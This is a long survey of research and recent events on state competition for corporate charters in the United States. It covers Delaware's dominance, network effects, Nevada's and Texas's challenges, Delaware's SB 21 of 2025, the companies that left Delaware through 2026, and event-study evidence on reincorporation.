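Kahan answers by asking why, in that case, so many newly public companies choose Delaware. Their owners want law that raises the share price, so Delaware's law is presumably better for a company's value than the alternatives, even if it favours managers on some points. If many states are competing, the critics would have to explain why none has specialised in law that protects shareholders and offered it to founders. If the other states aren't competing, their law must be even worse for shareholders than Delaware's, which is strange if competition causes the harm.

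Kahan argues that Delaware tries to satisfy both managers and shareholders. It takes a middle position when they disagree and concentrates on things both value, such as good courts and quick correction of bad decisions. Few existing companies leave, because no other state is better for both groups, and many new ones incorporate there. A state also has a long-term reason to please founders, because companies that go public now will pay it franchise tax for decades.

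But founders, like shareholders voting on a move, have to take a state's law as a package. Delaware's popularity with newly public companies is good evidence that its law as a whole is better than other states', but much weaker evidence that founders would have chosen its takeover rules if they could have picked those separately.

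## The case that states barely compete

Cary thought charter competition harmed shareholders and Winter thought it protected them, but both assumed that many states were competing. Two articles disputed this. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that only Delaware was seriously trying to attract public companies. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002), in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, agreed, but gave a different reason and drew a different conclusion about federal law.

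### What a charter was worth to other states

Kahan and Kamar found that most states taxed companies in ways that earned almost nothing from extra charters. They calculated the yearly tax on a hypothetical company with $600 million of assets. Apart from Delaware, only Georgia would have earned more than $1,000 a year by chartering such a company if it did no business in the state. If Georgia had attracted 2,000 public companies, about a fifth of the national total, it would have gained less than $9 million a year.

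Many people considered Nevada Delaware's main rival at the time. About 200 public companies based in other states had Nevada charters, and each paid $85 a year, for a total of $17,000. One-off fees from newly public companies brought the state's gain to $26,200 a year. Delaware was making a profit of about $500 million.

Charters also bring work to local lawyers, who might lobby for better corporate law. But Kahan and Kamar estimated that Delaware's lawyers earned only about $227 million in extra revenue in 2001, roughly the revenue of one large law firm outside New York, and most of that covered their time and expenses.

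States had also done little to attract companies. Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges sit without juries, cost about $2 million a year to run, so other states could have afforded something similar. By 2002 six of them had some kind of business court, but none had followed Delaware's model. New York set up the first in 1992 to clear a backlog of commercial cases, but still used juries and elected judges. North Carolina gave its court so little money for offices and clerks that a local newspaper reported on the shortage.

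The early antitakeover laws are even harder to explain as a bid for charters. Thirty-seven states passed laws, mostly in the 1970s, that protected local companies wherever they were chartered. A legislature that wanted to sell charters would have been unlikely to protect companies that had bought theirs elsewhere. States limited the protection to companies with local charters only after the Supreme Court struck down the broader kind of law.

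Romano found that new corporate laws spread among the states slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as inventions do in competitive industries. Kahan and Kamar replied that laws on highways, welfare and abortion spread the same way, because legislatures learn from one another. Romano also thinks that most states compete defensively, to keep the companies they already have. Kahan and Kamar thought states had even less money to gain from that, since a state can tax a local company's business wherever the company is chartered.

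### Why no state challenged Delaware

In Bebchuk and Hamdani's data, about a third of the 6,530 public companies had charters from their home states at the end of 1999. Of the rest, 85% had chosen Delaware, and Nevada came second with less than 4%. California had kept 273 of its own companies and attracted ten from other states. In practice, companies were choosing between their home state and Delaware.

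But Delaware's profits should have tempted other states to compete. Its franchise tax brought in about $600 million in 2001, and the state typically spent less than 3% of that revenue on its incorporation business. South Dakota, which had slightly fewer people, could have replaced 61% of its taxes with the same sum.

Kahan and Kamar think the main obstacles to competition are political. A new court costs money and uses up goodwill now, and may not bring in revenue until after the next election. In Pennsylvania, labour unions and public interest lawyers defeated a bill for a chancery court with appointed judges and no juries. New York makes a company's ten largest shareholders personally liable for unpaid wages, which is widely thought to drive charters away, but organised labour has blocked repeal. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that Delaware's politicians face elections and interest groups too.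 They think other small states stay out because they expect to lose.

The argument relies on Delaware's network benefits, meaning that its law becomes more useful to each company as more companies charter there. Suppose two states have identical statutes, but one charters 4,000 public companies and the other charters twenty. A board in each state wants to know whether it can refuse a takeover bid without asking its shareholders. In the larger state, another company has probably already litigated the question, so the board can learn roughly where it stands from a judge's opinion. In the smaller state, the board may have to bring the first case itself. Lawyers across the country also have more reason to learn the larger state's law, so good advice is cheaper and easier to find. Investors who know that law can use it to value shares in thousands of companies. Kahan adds that a company choosing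 a state cares about how many others will be there in the future, because it will need new precedents as well as old ones.

A challenger can't overcome this advantage just by charging less. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange paid an average franchise tax of $134,000 in 1999. If a Delaware charter is worth $200,000 a year more than a rival state's to a company paying that much, the rival couldn't attract the company even by charging nothing and would have to pay it to come.

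Offering better law is also difficult. The challenger would have to rewrite its statutes and build a court publicly, which would take years, and Delaware could copy the new statutes before many companies had moved. Companies could then get the improvement without leaving Delaware's network. Bebchuk and Hamdani call such a state a "stalking horse" because it would improve Delaware's law at its own expense. The new law would also have to appeal to managers, since only boards can propose a move. If the challenger did win half the market, the two states would probably cut their prices until neither made much money.

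Kahan doubts that competition is so hopeless. Delaware's profit margins are enormous, so the network benefits would have to be very large to stop another state from undercutting it with similar law. A monopolist should also raise its price until some customers leave. About half of public companies are chartered elsewhere, and they often cite Delaware's tax as a reason, which suggests that a rival could win some of them. Kahan also points out that controlling shareholders and hired chief executives want different kinds of protection, so a state could specialise, as Nevada has done with very lax law.

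The point about specialisation is the strongest of these, because Delaware could not copy every specialist's law without displeasing some of its own companies. The argument from price is weaker. Many companies outside Delaware are incorporated in their home states, perhaps because of local lawyers or political connections, and a third state might find them just as hard to attract as Delaware does.

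Kahan and Kamar also note that Delaware once challenged an established leader, New Jersey. But Delaware took the lead only after New Jersey tightened its law, which fits Bebchuk and Hamdani's account at least as well. Bebchuk and Hamdani claimed only that a rival would probably need Delaware to make a serious mistake, while Kahan and Kamar thought an ambitious governor might start competing at any time.

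### How much the network explains

*Network Effects in Corporate Governance* (Sanga, 2020) used the histories of more than 22,000 public companies from 1930 to 2010 to estimate how much of Delaware's lead comes from network effects. Delaware's share of public companies had changed little for half a century. Then the state suddenly became much more attractive to directors, because its Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in 1985 and its legislature let companies limit directors' liability in June 1986.

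Sanga reasoned that the first companies to go public after the change could respond only to the new law, because other companies' choices had not yet shifted. Later groups could respond both to the law and to the choices of the groups before them. Delaware's share of newly public companies jumped from 30% to 43%, reached 60% by 1990 and settled at 74% by 2000. If the first jump of 13 percentage points was a response to the law, the remaining 31 points, about 70% of the rise, came from network effects, meaning companies influencing one another.

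Sanga got 55% using only the twenty years around the change, and 71% using only twelve. Companies that were already public responded only a fifth as strongly as new ones, which suggests that even a cheap move faces considerable barriers.

The estimate assumes that nothing else made Delaware more attractive after 1986. Kahan doubts this, because in 1989 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that boards could refuse a takeover bid, and because the mix of home states among new companies may have changed. Kahan also notes that some companies may have joined in the first year because they expected others to follow, so the first jump may already include some of the network effect. Sanga answers the first objection by pointing out that more than 300 existing companies moved to Delaware in 1987 and 1988, but by 1989 the rate of moves had fallen back to its old level and hardly changed afterwards.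 If later changes in the law had mattered much, they should have produced another wave of moves.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the network is useful. Companies may follow one another because a widely used law works better, because they take other companies' choices as evidence of quality, or because nobody gets blamed for choosing Delaware. Sanga found that, adjusting for company size and similar factors, Delaware companies' shares beat other companies' by 3.4% a year in the four years after the 1986 statute. This would fit a network with real value, but the unadjusted difference was not statistically significant.

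### Law that is hard to copy

In 1998 Ehud Kamar argued that vague law helps Delaware keep its lead. Another state can easily copy a precise rule, such as the 85% threshold in Delaware's antitakeover statute. A standard that depends on whether directors had reason to suspect wrongdoing is much harder to copy, because a state that adopted the same words would still need judges who apply them as Delaware's do. Kahan and Kamar explain that vague standards make a specialist court more important, and that political opposition makes it difficult for other states to create one.

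Delaware's vague corporate law makes companies incorporated there pay for more legal advice and lawsuits. Delaware can impose this cost because other states have so few corporate cases that their law is even harder to predict.

Delaware's lead may not explain why its law is vague. *Indeterminacy in Corporate Law* compares Delaware with Germany and the United Kingdom, where charter competition cannot explain vague law, and finds that both rely on vague standards at least as heavily as Delaware does. Legislators everywhere may use such standards because they can't foresee every way a director might misbehave. Vague standards could still protect Delaware's position even if nobody adopted them for that purpose.

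### Lawyers and investors who choose what they know

Using the forms that private companies file when they sell shares to investors, *The Delaware Trap* (Anderson 2018) found that one of the most important influences on where a company incorporated was the law firm it used around the time of its founding. According to Kahan's summary, sophisticated law firms with national practices tended to recommend Delaware, while those that practised in a single state tended to recommend that state. This is a simpler explanation for many companies' choices than the one both sides of the original debate assumed, which was that companies compare the laws on offer.

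Kahan reports that Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim found no evidence that the quality of a state's judges or the flexibility of its law affected where venture-backed start-ups incorporated. Start-ups with more out-of-state investors were more likely to choose Delaware. They were less likely to do so if an investor had already backed a company chartered in the start-up's home state. The scholars concluded that investors prefer law they already know.

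This habit can be sensible. If a start-up in Ohio has investors in California, New York and Texas, Delaware law may be the only corporate law they all know, and learning another could cost more than any improvement is worth. A lawyer's habit is more worrying, because the lawyer may recommend a state to avoid sharing fees with another firm. Either way, a legislature that improves its law will attract few companies if their advisers never consider that state.

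Robert Daines found that a company's law firm is still linked to its choice of state when it goes public. But Kahan notes that a company may choose its law firm and its state together at that point, so the lawyers may not be causing the choice of state.

Choosing a state out of habit would do little harm if the choice hardly affected a company's value. Anderson and Jeffrey Manns tested this with mergers between companies from different states, since a merger moves one company's assets under the law of the survivor's state. If investors valued Delaware law, they should have responded better when Delaware companies bought others than when companies from elsewhere bought Delaware ones. Kahan reports that the returns were statistically indistinguishable. In a reply to a reader of *The Delaware Delusion* (2015), Anderson wrote that investors don't care about corporate law, so lawyers do individual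 clients no real harm by choosing Delaware. But merger announcements move share prices for many reasons, so the test could easily miss a benefit of half a percent, which would be worth $50 million to a $10 billion company.

### Choice without competition

Companies can choose freely among fifty states' laws even if most legislatures never think about attracting them. Kahan and Kamar argue that those legislatures respond mainly to whoever lobbies them, usually local managers and corporate lawyers. On this view, too little competition hurts shareholders. Delaware has to keep managers from preferring the other states, so its law favours managers more than it would if those states also competed for shareholders' approval.

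Bebchuk and Hamdani reach a similar conclusion from Delaware's lack of rivals. A state that can offer mediocre rules without losing many companies has little reason to find the best ones, so Delaware's success doesn't show that each of its rules is efficient. They want federal law to create more competition by offering a national charter and letting shareholders start a move to another state. Kahan and Kamar are less sure that the federal government would do better, since managers lobby Congress as well.

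By 2002 scholars had used charter competition as a model for securities regulation, bankruptcy and environmental law. Some wanted to repeal federal securities law and leave the subject to the states, arguing that competition had worked so well for charters. Kahan and Kamar replied that letting companies choose their regulator does not give regulators a reason to compete. Each regulator would need to gain something from attracting companies, soon enough to matter to the politicians in charge. In corporate charters, the best-known example of regulatory competition, they could find only one state that gained in this way.

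## What companies choose and how states respond

If managers decide where companies incorporate and want protection from takeovers, states with more antitakeover statutes should keep more of their local companies and attract more from elsewhere. If managers have to please investors, those states should lose companies. Several scholars have tested these predictions against data on where companies incorporate. The departures from Delaware since 2024 are another test, because they show how a state responds when companies threaten to leave.

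### Do antitakeover statutes attract companies?

At the end of 1999, Illinois chartered only 11% of the public companies headquartered there, while Minnesota chartered 75%. Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms’ Decisions Where to Incorporate*, tried to explain the difference, using the same 6,530 companies as Bebchuk and Hamdani. After adjusting for differences such as population, income and company size, they estimated that a state with none of the standard antitakeover statutes would keep 23% of its local companies, and that the full set would raise this to about half. States with more of these statutes also attracted more companies from elsewhere.

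Pennsylvania, Ohio and Massachusetts had gone further than the other states. Ohio had a law like Pennsylvania's harsh statute of 1990, and Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on its companies. Even Romano considered these laws extreme, but Bebchuk and Cohen found no sign that the three states had lost companies because of them. Subramanian (2002), in *The Influence of Antitakeover Statutes on Incorporation Choice*, studied companies that changed their state of incorporation in the 1990s and found that they did leave these three states, although they tended to move towards ordinary antitakeover statutes, or at least not away from them.

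Both studies favour the critics on ordinary statutes. On extreme ones, Subramanian's evidence is probably better, because a company that moves has clearly made a decision, whereas many of the companies in a 1999 snapshot had chosen their state long before it passed these laws. If he is right, competition between states lowers standards, but not nearly as far as it could.

The statutes may not be why companies stayed, though. A large employer in a small state can often persuade the legislature to pass a law against takeovers. It may also expect friendlier treatment from local judges and officials if it keeps its charter there. Such a state would have more antitakeover statutes and keep more of its companies' charters, even if no company stayed because of the statutes. Bebchuk and Cohen found some evidence of this local influence, since large companies were more likely to have a home-state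 charter if the state was small.

In *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, Eldar and Magnolfi (2020) tried to avoid this problem by following companies over time. They searched public filings from 1995 to 2013 to find where each company was incorporated each year, which gave them more than 80,000 observations of about 8,700 companies. Most companies stay in the same state in most years, and a company that stays may like its state's law or may not have thought about it. Eldar and Magnolfi therefore assume that an existing public company reconsiders its state only in some years, and they estimate how often from the data. In their model, a company that reconsiders compares every state's takeover statutes, its rules on managers' liability, and advantages that are harder to measure, such as its courts.

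Eldar and Magnolfi found that companies of average size and average institutional ownership avoided antitakeover statutes and laws that shield officers from lawsuits. Large companies with many institutional owners avoided them more strongly. Eldar and Magnolfi's model predicts that Delaware would lose about 11% of its market share, and $35 million to $70 million a year in franchise tax, if it adopted stronger antitakeover law. When they reran Bebchuk and Cohen's analysis with an adjustment for each state's permanent characteristics, the statutes now appeared to drive companies away. The adjustment in effect compares Indiana before and after a new statute instead of comparing Indiana with California.

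This is the best evidence from companies' choices for Winter's side of the debate, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how often companies reconsider. Most states had also passed their main antitakeover statutes by the early 1990s, so a comparison of the same state before and after a change covers few changes if it starts in 1995.

### The poison pill

The poison pill is a problem for all three studies, which test whether companies chose a state for its antitakeover statutes. Since 1985 the pill has given boards a stronger defence that needs neither a statute nor a shareholder vote. Wisconsin's law, for example, only delayed mergers, and a pill may keep a hostile bidder from ever buying a stake large enough for that delay to matter.

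Kahan therefore finds it unclear why most antitakeover statutes should affect where a company incorporates. In his study of companies going public, the quality of a state's judges and the flexibility of its law significantly affected the choice. The antitakeover statutes had no significant effect once he adjusted for these factors. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, reanalysed the statutes' effects with newer methods and found little evidence that any were consistent.

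If the statutes barely matter, companies' apparent attraction to them is weak evidence that managers were seeking protection, and companies' apparent aversion to them is weak evidence that investors stopped managers from getting it. The statutes might instead reflect something else about a state, such as judges and politicians who tend to side with local managers. That could still support the critics, but none of these studies measures it directly.

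The Massachusetts law is an exception because it strengthened the pill by requiring staggered boards. A bidder can persuade shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel the pill. With a staggered board, the bidder usually has to win two annual elections to gain a majority, and few bidders will wait that long. The law therefore gave managers something valuable, but it may not have harmed shareholders. Daines, Li and Wang (2016), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, found that Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, rose on average at the companies that had to adopt staggered boards. They suggest that young companies benefit because investors know less about them than their managers do. Companies that stayed in Massachusetts may therefore have had a good reason.

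Companies also write takeover defences into their own charters, where ties to a home state matter less. In *Do IPO Charters Maximize Firm Value?*, Daines and Klausner (2001) found that these defences were common even among newly public companies with fund backing. They then tested two reasons why shareholders might want such defences. A defence could help the board bargain for a higher price, or it could protect managers from investors who can't yet see that a long-term plan is working.

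Neither explanation fit what Daines and Klausner found. Companies protected their managers most where takeovers were most likely and where outsiders could most easily judge managers' performance. Those managers least need protection from investors who misunderstand them. This favours the critics and weakens the claim that founders always choose the terms that make their company most valuable. However, takeover defences were no more common where managers seemed able to take large private benefits, which is where the critics would most expect them.

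### Shareholder rights over a century

If states had been racing in either direction, their law should have changed a lot. In *The Race to the Bottom Recalculated*, Cheffins, Bank and Wells (2014) scored the corporate law of Delaware and Illinois back to 1899. They also scored the model act, which dates from 1950 and which many states have copied. Their main index of state law gives a point for each of six shareholder rights, such as voting by proxy and calling a meeting.

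Delaware scored four points in 1899. It dropped to three in 1967, when it stopped giving existing shareholders an automatic right to buy new shares before outsiders could, and still scored three in 2014. Illinois fell from five points to four when it made the same change in 1982. The model act started with all six points and lost one in 1969 and another in 1984.

Cheffins and colleagues conclude that state law became only slightly less protective, and that there was not much of a race. This supports the scholars who think states barely compete. So does the comparison with Illinois, which made little effort to sell charters but gave up the same right as Delaware, though later. The decline in protection doesn't show whether the change was good or bad for shareholders, because Winter's side also expected states to drop rights, some of which it thought cost more than they were worth.

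But the index omits much of what the two sides disagree about. None of the six rights concerns takeovers, so a state could let its boards block every bid without losing a point. Delaware also gets the point for protecting minority shareholders because they can sue, regardless of what they must prove to win. Protection generally rose on two broader indices that include federal law, and rose dramatically on one. Cheffins and colleagues attribute this mostly to federal rules adopted since the 1930s, which more than made up for the decline in state law.

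### Nevada's customers

Nevada was long the clearest case of a state using weak liability rules to attract companies. Michal Barzuza, a law professor, argued in 2012 that it did so deliberately. The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History* (2026) describes the companies Barzuza had in mind as small ones with a controlling owner who worries about lawsuits.

Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, which means putting their own interests ahead of the company's. In 2001 Nevada freed directors and officers from most liability for disloyalty as well. Suppose a director sells land to the company for too much, but honestly believes the price is fair. A Delaware court could order the director to repay the difference. In Nevada, shareholders would have to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation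 of the law.

Nevada also gave itself a financial incentive to attract these companies by raising its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003, according to Kahan. Even so, 200 companies paying the maximum would bring in only $2.2 million a year. Nevada came to charter about 6–7% of the companies incorporated outside their home states.

Eldar and Magnolfi confirm that Nevada appeals mainly to small companies with few institutional owners. Their model predicts that Nevada would lose companies if it adopted Delaware's law, because it would give up its speciality without gaining Delaware's courts or precedents. Delaware could not copy Nevada's law without alienating investors in its large companies, and it had little reason to try, because those companies pay most of its franchise tax. This is an exception to Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument that Delaware would copy any improvement a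 challenger made. Nevada's success therefore supports Kahan's view that a state can compete by specialising.

Nevada's effect on shareholders is less clear. Insiders who own much of a small company may want to avoid lawsuits over their self-dealing, as critics would expect. But a lawsuit costs a small company far more, relative to its size, than it costs a large one, so outside shareholders in small companies might also gain from a law that discourages suits.

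Nevada passed another law in May 2025 that presumes a controlling shareholder's deal to be fair if disinterested directors approve it. But the state still has no equivalent of the Court of Chancery, and creating a separate business court with appointed judges would require approval from the legislature and then the voters.

### The Tesla ruling and Delaware's reply

Delaware's troubles began with a pay package that Tesla granted Elon Musk in 2018. It gave him stock options worth as much as $56 billion if the company met ambitious targets, and shareholders approved it. In January 2024 the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Kathaleen McCormick, cancelled the grant. Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla, but McCormick found that he had controlled the negotiations. She therefore applied Delaware's strictest test, entire fairness, which requires a controlling shareholder to prove that both the process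 and the price were fair.

Musk urged companies never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved to Texas that June. Its shareholders also approved the pay package again. In December, McCormick ruled that the new vote could not revive the package and awarded the lawyers who had brought the case $345 million, according to *Is “DExit” real?* by Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers. A year later, the Delaware Supreme Court replaced the cancellation with damages of $1, which let Musk keep the pay. Delaware had by then rewritten part of its law.

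Besides the Tesla ruling, a 2024 decision by the Delaware Supreme Court also worried controlling shareholders. Delaware's courts had long applied the strict test when a controller bought out the other shareholders, unless both independent directors and a majority of those other shareholders had approved the deal. The 2024 decision confirmed that the same rule covered every deal in which a controlling shareholder had a conflict of interest. Early in 2025, several controlling shareholders announced plans to leave the state.

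Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 25 March 2025. *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21* (Pacces, 2026) explains its main provisions. When a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest in a deal, approval from either a committee of at least two disinterested directors or a majority of the other shareholders is now enough. Only buyouts of the other shareholders still need both approvals. Directors count as disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's independence standards, unless a plaintiff has strong evidence against them. Nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder, so Musk would not have counted as one at Tesla. SB 21 also limits which company records shareholders can inspect, and shareholders often need such records to build a case.

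A controlling shareholder will usually prefer to ask the directors for approval, because a shareholder vote costs more and is more likely to fail. But the directors may be reluctant to refuse, because the controlling shareholder often decides whether they keep their seats. The founder in the earlier self-dealing example, who owned 30% of the company, would fall below the new threshold.

Critics called SB 21 a "billionaire's bill" and supporters called it a "course correction", but both sides agree that the legislature acted because it feared companies would leave. It also acted unusually fast. Delaware normally changes its corporate law through slow cooperation among the legislature, the courts and the state bar association, and Pacces thinks the rush may have damaged the state's reputation for careful lawmaking.

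Pacces nonetheless defends much of the bill. He thinks Delaware's courts had become too suspicious of controlling shareholders, some of whom make their companies more valuable by pursuing a plan that the market doubts. The courts can still refuse to protect a deal if the directors weren't truly independent or the shareholders weren't properly informed. He also notes that new incorporations in Delaware rose in 2025, although he concedes that companies may have had no better place to go. But share prices of controlled companies fell around the announcement.

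A shareholder soon challenged SB 21 in a lawsuit claiming that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset. A committee of directors had approved the deal without a vote of the other shareholders. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21*. The court also held that the law could apply to deals made before it passed, unless a lawsuit was already pending.

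SB 21 fits Bebchuk's theory well, since Delaware sided with controlling shareholders on self-dealing as soon as several of them threatened to leave. The bill may still have been an improvement if the courts had gone too far, because a legislature can correct a mistake for self-interested reasons.

Delaware's response also bears on Romano's theory that the state's dependence on the franchise tax works as a pledge to companies. Delaware acted quickly when its revenue was at risk, as she would predict. But minority shareholders had also relied on the state's law, and Delaware weakened their protection, even for some past deals. They could not threaten to leave, so the pledge seems to protect those who can move their company elsewhere.

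### Who left Delaware

Delaware's courts had meanwhile made it easier for companies to leave. Tripadvisor's board wanted to move the company to Nevada, and shareholders sued, arguing that its controlling shareholder would gain from Nevada's weaker liability rules. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this benefit was too speculative to justify the strict fairness test. Hoggatt and colleagues explain that courts will therefore usually defer to a board that decides to move, unless it is trying to escape something concrete, such as a pending lawsuit.

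Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and the start of July 2026, and five that moved in. This is a real change, because Delaware had gained slightly more companies than it lost in 2022 and 2023, but it is a small one. There were 3,579 listed American companies of that size in June 2026, so even if Delaware charters only half of them, it lost fewer than 2% in two and a half years.

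But the pace has increased. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The journalist Craig Anderson (2026) reports in *The race for corporate America* that Nevada and Texas had 29 announced arrivals by early July, compared with 36 in all of 2025. These counts include smaller companies and moves from other states. SB 21 evidently did not end the departures, although some lawyers think it slowed them.

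Many of the companies that left had a controlling shareholder. At six of the twelve that left in 2026, one shareholder had more than a third of the votes. At two of those six, Samsara and Resolute Holdings, shareholders approved the move in writing, without a meeting. Dell's shareholders approved its move to Texas in June, as Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas* reports, but Michael Dell held 78% of the votes and could have approved it alone.

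Companies without a controlling shareholder had much closer votes, with the notable exception of ExxonMobil. The figures below come from Jetley and Mulford.

| Company | Date of move | New state | Votes in favour | Largest shareholder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2024 | Texas | 63% | Elon Musk, 22% |
| Datadog | April 2026 | Nevada | 57% | Olivier Pomel, 17% |
| ArcBest | May 2026 | Texas | 63% | BlackRock, 15% |
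| FirstCash | June 2026 | Texas | 54% | BlackRock, 11% |
| Dell | June 2026 | Texas | at least 94% | Michael Dell, 78% |
| ExxonMobil | July 2026 | Texas | 71% | Vanguard, 9% |

Some boards failed to win shareholder approval to reincorporate. Archer Aviation, a maker of electric aircraft, asked its shareholders in June 2026 to approve a move to Texas, but only 31% of the votes were in favour. Texas Capital, a Dallas bank, also fell short when it sought approval to move from Delaware to Texas. Kline (2026), in *Why one bank is determined to reincorporate in Texas*, reported in July that the bank's chief executive planned to ask shareholders again.

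These defeats support Kahan's claim that institutional investors do not simply approve whatever a board proposes. But the defeats may make shareholders look more hostile than they are, because shares that nobody votes usually count against a move.

ExxonMobil's shareholder vote is harder to count as evidence for either side. Race-to-the-top scholars can argue that informed investors saw value in Texas law, since they approved the move against the advice of two proxy advisers. Critics can reply that a majority accepted a package whose worst parts the company might adopt later. ExxonMobil moved from New Jersey, so Delaware lost no business, but the move does show that Delaware is no longer the obvious destination for a large company.

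Several of the biggest companies that moved their charters to Texas, including ExxonMobil, Dell and Tesla, already had their headquarters there. Bebchuk and Cohen's finding that companies prefer their home state may therefore explain part of Texas's success. Many large Texas companies had Delaware charters, so the state could gain substantial business without attracting companies from elsewhere. Coinbase is a more impressive gain because it isn't based in Texas.

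Price also matters, at least for small companies. Anderson reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, which is based in Colorado, told its shareholders that reincorporating in Nevada would replace $200,000 a year in Delaware franchise tax with $650 in fees. This supports Kahan's argument that Delaware charges enough to leave room for cheaper competitors.

### Where new companies go

Companies going public are a better test of what investors want, because founders bear the cost if investors dislike the law. Delaware's share of these companies, again counting only those worth at least $250 million, was above 80% from 2022 to 2024. It fell to 77% in 2025 and rose to 87% in the first half of 2026, according to Jetley and Mulford. Delaware incorporations of all kinds also rose 30% from 2024 to 2025, according to a count by Verstein that the SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative cites.

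These figures support the defenders of competition. If founders thought that SB 21 had seriously weakened investors' protection, and that investors would pay less as a result, we would expect some of them to have incorporated elsewhere. But Nevada and Texas had gone further than Delaware in favouring managers, so a founder who wanted stricter law than SB 21 had no obvious alternative.

By market value, Delaware chartered only 7% of the companies that went public in the first half of 2026, because SpaceX, worth about $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. Investors still bought about $85 billion of SpaceX's shares, even though Musk controls most of the votes. They may have paid less because of Texas law, but nobody can observe what they would have paid for the same company with a Delaware charter. The sale at least shows that a founder whom enough investors want to back can choose the law he prefers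 and still raise a great deal of money.

### Can Texas promise stable law?

Texas has done more to attract companies than Kahan and Kamar found in any state except Delaware in 2002. It opened a business court with appointed judges in September 2024. In its first year the court received 192 cases and issued 42 written opinions, according to Hoggatt and colleagues. In May 2025 the legislature passed the law behind the 3% ownership threshold for shareholder lawsuits. The same law wrote into statute the rule that courts should defer to directors' business decisions. It also limited shareholders' access to emails and text messages when they inspect company records.

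This supports Kahan and Kamar's prediction that a state might start competing when its politics changed, and counts against Bebchuk and Hamdani's view that challengers would see no point in competing. However, the motive differs from the one Cary described. Anderson cites a corporate lawyer, David Berger, who thinks Texas wants companies to move some of their operations there and has little interest in the fees.

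A state's politics can also change back. On 3 November 2026, Texas voters replaced all three judges on the court that hears appeals from the business court. They also gave Democrats a majority in the state House and elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who will choose the business court's judges in 2028. Republicans kept the state Senate and Supreme Court.

Justin Fox, in Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), uses Romano's theory of the pledge to argue that this strengthens Delaware. Delaware got 26.6% of its revenue from the companies it charters in the year that ended in June 2026, so a government of either party has a strong reason to keep them satisfied. In Texas the equivalent revenue is too small for the state's accounts to list separately.

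None of Texas's corporate statutes has changed, and a Republican Senate can block their repeal. The 3% threshold is a precise rule that new judges can't easily reinterpret. But much of corporate law depends on how judges apply broad standards, and Texas has few precedents to constrain them. A company that moved there partly because it expected sympathetic judges now has less reason to expect them.

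Texas's desire for the offices and jobs that companies bring is a weak pledge, because a company can give up its Texas charter without closing its Texas offices. If Romano is right, some boards that were considering Texas will now wait or stay in Delaware. Shareholders will vote on most proposals to move at annual meetings in spring 2027.

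## What share prices and firm values show

A company's choice of state shows what the people in charge prefer, which may not be what its shareholders prefer. Economists have therefore looked for the effects of corporate law in the stock market. If investors think one state's law protects them better than another's, they should pay more for shares in the companies it governs. Most tests are either event studies, which follow share prices around a piece of news, or comparisons of Tobin's q, which show how highly investors value one group of companies relative to another.

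### How the two methods work

Suppose a company announces that it will move its charter from Ohio to Delaware, and its shares rise 1.6% that day. The shares have typically moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the stock market. The market rose 0.5% that day, so a researcher would have expected the shares to rise 0.6% anyway. The remaining 1.0% is the abnormal return. If the company is worth $10 billion, investors have added about $100 million to its value that the market's rise doesn't explain.

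One company's abnormal return means little, because a share price can easily rise or fall by 2% or 3% on a day without important news. An event study therefore averages the abnormal returns of many companies. If individual returns typically differ from the expected return by 3%, the average for 100 companies has a standard error of 0.3%, and a true gain of 1% would stand out. Averaging reduces random variation, but if companies tend to announce a move when they also have other good news, the average will include the effect of that news.

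Tobin's q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Suppose two companies each own assets that would cost $5 billion to replace, and investors value the Delaware company at $6.3 billion and the other at $6 billion. Their q values are 1.26 and 1.20, so the Delaware company has a 5% premium. Researchers make this comparison across many companies and adjust for differences such as size and industry. They often use the accounting value of the assets because replacement cost is hard to observe. The method can include companies that have never changed their state of incorporation, but the companies being compared may differ in ways researchers can't measure.

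### Gains of about 1%

When Bebchuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2002, there had been eight event studies of reincorporations, most of them moves to Delaware. They set aside the two oldest, one of which measured returns over the two years before each move. Of the other six, Romano's 1985 study of 150 companies found the largest abnormal return, 4.18%. Three found gains of about 1%, and two found no statistically significant gain. One of those two was the largest study of the six, in which Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen measured −0.15% across 294 companies. Weighted by the number of companies, the six studies average 1.16%, but without Romano's study the average is only about 0.3%.

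Supporters of charter competition had treated such findings as close to decisive. Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that the findings "fatally undermine" the race-to-the-bottom position. Bebchuk and colleagues replied that a 1% gain is about what companies got from adopting confidential shareholder voting, a reform few people consider important. They also doubted that the law had caused the gain, because companies choose when to move.

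Of Romano's 150 companies, 63 were pursuing a programme of acquisitions, which investors often welcome. Managers may also schedule the vote for when business is good, since contented shareholders are more likely to approve. Several of the studies found that shares had risen unusually fast before the move. Other managers move their company because they fear a takeover. Investors who notice this may push up the price in the hope of a bid, even if they dislike the new state's takeover law.

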